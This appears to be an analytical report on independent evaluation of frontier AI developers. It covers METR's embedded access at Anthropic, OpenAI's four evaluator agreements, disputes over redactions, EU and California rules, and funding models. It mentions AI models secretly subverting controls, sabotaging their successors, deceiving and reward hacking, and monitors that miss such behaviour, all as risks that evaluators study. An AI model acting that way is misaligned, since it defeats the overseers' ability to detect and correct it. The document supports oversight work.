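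No complete list of flaws exists for a real system, so the organisers would need to plant some. Suppose they plant 40, and the inside team finds 24 and the outside team 30, with 20 in common. The outsiders would have found 10 flaws that the insiders missed, and the insiders 4 that the outsiders missed. If the teams were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Even a carefully controlled experiment would therefore need many more planted flaws, or a much larger difference between the teams, to show that outsiders were better.

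## Who controls an outside evaluation

METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reached its own conclusions and published them in November. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers mostly couldn't check METR's conclusions.

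METR was measuring the pace of research, not looking for vulnerabilities, but outside security testers have to negotiate the same terms. An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others.

### The parts of independence

Whether an evaluation is independent depends on the answers to six questions:

- Who selects the tester? A developer can pick one it expects to be lenient and drop one that was harsh.
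- Who pays? A tester who relies on the developer for income has a reason to keep it happy.
- Who sets the scope? A tester who may look only at jailbreaks won't find a backdoor.
- How much access and time does the tester get?
- Who decides what to publish?
- Who has to act on the result?

In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the participants controlled only their methods, and Anthropic decided nearly everything else. An outsider who buys an account, finds a jailbreak and posts it online controls nearly everything, but has only black-box access, and nobody has to respond. Government testers fall in between, because they pay their own staff but usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release.

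Outside evaluators who have more freedom tend to get less access, because the developer owns what they need to examine and can set conditions for seeing it.

Developers usually present outside testing as an addition to their own. OpenAI says that independent evaluations supplement the ones it runs under its Preparedness Framework, and that outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, also says that outside assessment complements the work of internal teams. This division of labour is sensible because only the developer can test every checkpoint. But outside testing works as a check on the developer only if the outsiders can examine the developer's own claims and say publicly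 if those claims are wrong.

### Levels of access and assurance

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to the model's weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues (2026) separate it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They then propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
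|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outside evaluators more access reduces false negatives, where a test misses a real danger. More access also increases the risk of leaks and takes more of the developer's and the evaluator's time, but they think technical protections and safeguards borrowed from other industries could probably deal with these problems.

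The levels combine things that developers can grant separately. METR says that when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. None of these requires access to the weights, but an interview might reveal a gap in the company's monitoring that prompting the model would not. A tester with the weights might still not know what safeguards the finished product has.

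*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) instead grades audits by how much confidence they can justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

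An evaluator with excellent access could still give weak assurance. If a developer chooses one training run and hands over everything about it, the evaluator can say a lot about that run but very little about the others.

### How much time testers get

Outside testers usually have days to evaluate a model before its release. Under the embedded arrangements of late 2026, evaluators work on the developer's premises and within its systems, and they have weeks or months.

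| Evaluator | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra before release | Three days |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 before release | 10 business days |
| METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face attack | Six days at OpenAI |
| METR | The pace of research at Anthropic | About 11 weeks |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks (planned) |
| Apollo Research | Subversion by OpenAI's models | Four months (planned) |

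The 11 weeks ran from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The extra time lets evaluators ask for missing data and repeat an experiment that went wrong, which is hard to do in three days. It doesn't necessarily make the work more thorough, because the longer projects have broader subjects.

When testing starts also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The early checkpoints gave them more time to test, and the final candidates let them check whether their earlier results still held.

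Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even long tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some risks. A model could sabotage its successor while still in internal use. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing the model alone won't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every place where staff run the model. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before any test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the example does support it.

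### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside teams ongoing, "employee-like" access. The teams would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work under these terms. The company uses evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the unpublished information and tell the public what they conclude.

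NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

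Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. In return, the team can't share what it learns with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

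Anthropic gives new evaluators less access at first so it can find out whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is a reasonable precaution, but it lets Anthropic decide who gets broader rights. A first-tier evaluator that hopes for those rights has a reason to avoid annoying the company, and it also needs permission to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of each:

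- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, which specialises in looking inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.
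- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide code, datasets, records of training runs and intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold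 anything merely because it is unflattering.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the evaluator's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, along with selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

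| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four questions about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, and approval of facts learned only from staff | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
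| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That it considers redactions excessive | How redactions and missing evidence affect its conclusions | What it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction on Transluce. OpenAI will let it study at least one such model, and some of the most serious risks arise before release, as Apollo argued. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. That committee oversees OpenAI and will get the unredacted report, but outsiders won't know what it does with the information.

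Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined a request and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish what it learns from interviews.

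### The argument over redactions

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had called for "editorial independence". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said Reuters' report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

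Both companies had reviewed evaluators' work before. OpenAI, for example, had the right to review the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Embedded evaluators pose a greater risk to the companies, because someone who spends months inside one laboratory could take its methods to another. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Either measure would protect secrets, but employees may be less candid when a colleague is listening, and few organisations have the skills to replace an evaluator who is busy at a competitor.

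A trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. For example, in its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. Publishing the details of how AI had helped would let readers judge this claim, but it would also let competitors copy Anthropic's methods.

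Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies accelerate too, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said that this study was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights there.

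McCandlish's argument is plausible, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the redacted material. They have to rely on METR's description of the problem. METR could say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. From these disclosures, readers can tell how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, although they still can't check it.

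METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, a comparison it could make only because it had confidential access to a private version.

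### How far the agreements fall short of the pledge

Most critics of OpenAI's agreements support outside assessment but think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might learn what staff are worried about. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, its team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee can't use this route to report a problem quietly.

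Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI was quietly retreating from it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet the pledge. He is most sceptical about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like contracting for OpenAI. He also cites, as relevant to Goodfire's motives, a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

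OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company calls the access "deep" and says it will help assessors find failures that OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with pilots, but a weaker reason to keep a list of approved employees. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it encouraged its staff to talk to METR.

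The evaluators take a middle position. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits and redactions. But evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason not to complain about their terms, so a polite announcement is only weak evidence that the terms are adequate.

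In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in a way that might prevent it from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Researchers at Nightingale shared the concern. The report is secondhand, and the work is unfinished. If the report is accurate, the pilot's most informative result may be that it could not answer these questions, and Apollo's right to explain the pilot's limits will have mattered more than its right to publish findings.

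Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, criticizes Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. A rough calculation supports him. Six people would need almost two years of full-time work to spend ten minutes on each of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review. They will therefore have to sample the records or rely on AI to read them, with the problems METR encountered at OpenAI.

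### Who has to act on the findings

Evaluators can be completely free to publish and still have no power to change what a developer does. Anthropic's tiers set out what evaluators can see and publish, but they don't specify what the company must do if evaluators find something serious. Transluce can appeal disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but this gives it no power over a release.

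Publication can still put pressure on a company. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that concluded Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, and found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR criticised the small sample in a survey of Anthropic's staff and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR published one review of the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first to readers.

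Outsiders can find an error like the one about the missing answer in an afternoon, but only if they have the underlying data. METR published its review in May, three months after Opus 4.6 came out in February. That was too late to delay the release, though the findings could still improve the next report.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires security testing for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, and conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Act leaves open whether employees or outsiders do the testing.

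Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate their models, with two exceptions. They don't need outsiders if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They also don't need them if they searched early and couldn't find anybody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

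Both exceptions are understandable, because developers release many small updates and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether they apply. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail, and Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels partly to provide that detail.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report how far third parties were involved in their assessments. A developer that involved no third parties can comply by saying so. California legislators have also considered rules for the evaluators themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state license private bodies to certify models and giving developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among several such bodies, the lenient ones would tend to get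 more business. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report auditors' misconduct.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The agreements can therefore satisfy the accord and still fall short of what Altman promised two weeks before it.

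### Auditors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that METR's evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't remove its examiners. The examiners work for a government that can demand documents, restrict the bank's business and fine it.

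Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people being audited, would generally have to step aside.

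The point about authority is the strongest. Goodwill can't replace authority, because an arrangement that depends on goodwill is most likely to end when an evaluator finds something very expensive to fix. The point about social ties is harder to assess. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in 2026, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, though a more distant one might have been harsher. Accountancy can also have strict rules because it has many qualified people. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude most of the people who can test a frontier model.

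Ordinary financial auditing is a closer match on one important point, because the client pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. In response, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. Companies still paid for their own audits, but the Act required independent board members to hire the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

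AI evaluators have few of these protections. They also have no equivalent of agreed accounting standards. An accountant can say that a company broke a particular rule about recording revenue, while an AI evaluator often has to argue about what the rule should be. Some standards are starting to appear. Transluce, for instance, will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 covers how an evaluator worked, which is easier to standardise than how safe a model has to be.

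### Who should pay

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of their work together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would use it to hire evaluators.

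The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) Assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors working under the new rules reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

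The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. Random assignment may have mattered as much. Suppose five honest evaluators differ only in how strict they are, and two of them would judge a model unsafe. A developer who knows their reputations can always choose one of the other three. If somebody else picks at random, the developer gets one of the two strict evaluators 40% of the time. Pooling the money wouldn't help here if the developer still chose the evaluator.

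Laboratory tests of smoke are also easier to repeat than tests of a language model. Rechecking kept the Gujarat auditors honest partly because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. To recheck a test of a language model, a second evaluator would need the same checkpoint, tools and records from the developer, which could refuse to provide them.

Industry funding isn't necessarily a problem. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay. The office is protected from their influence because a bank can't withhold its fee if it dislikes an examiner's report.

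Independent funding alone doesn't protect an evaluator from pressure by developers. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models and free tokens to run them, which it also uses for its research and engineering. A developer could punish METR by cutting off that access. A pooled fund wouldn't prevent this unless the law, or a contract that the developer couldn't easily cancel, also guaranteed the evaluator's right to test.
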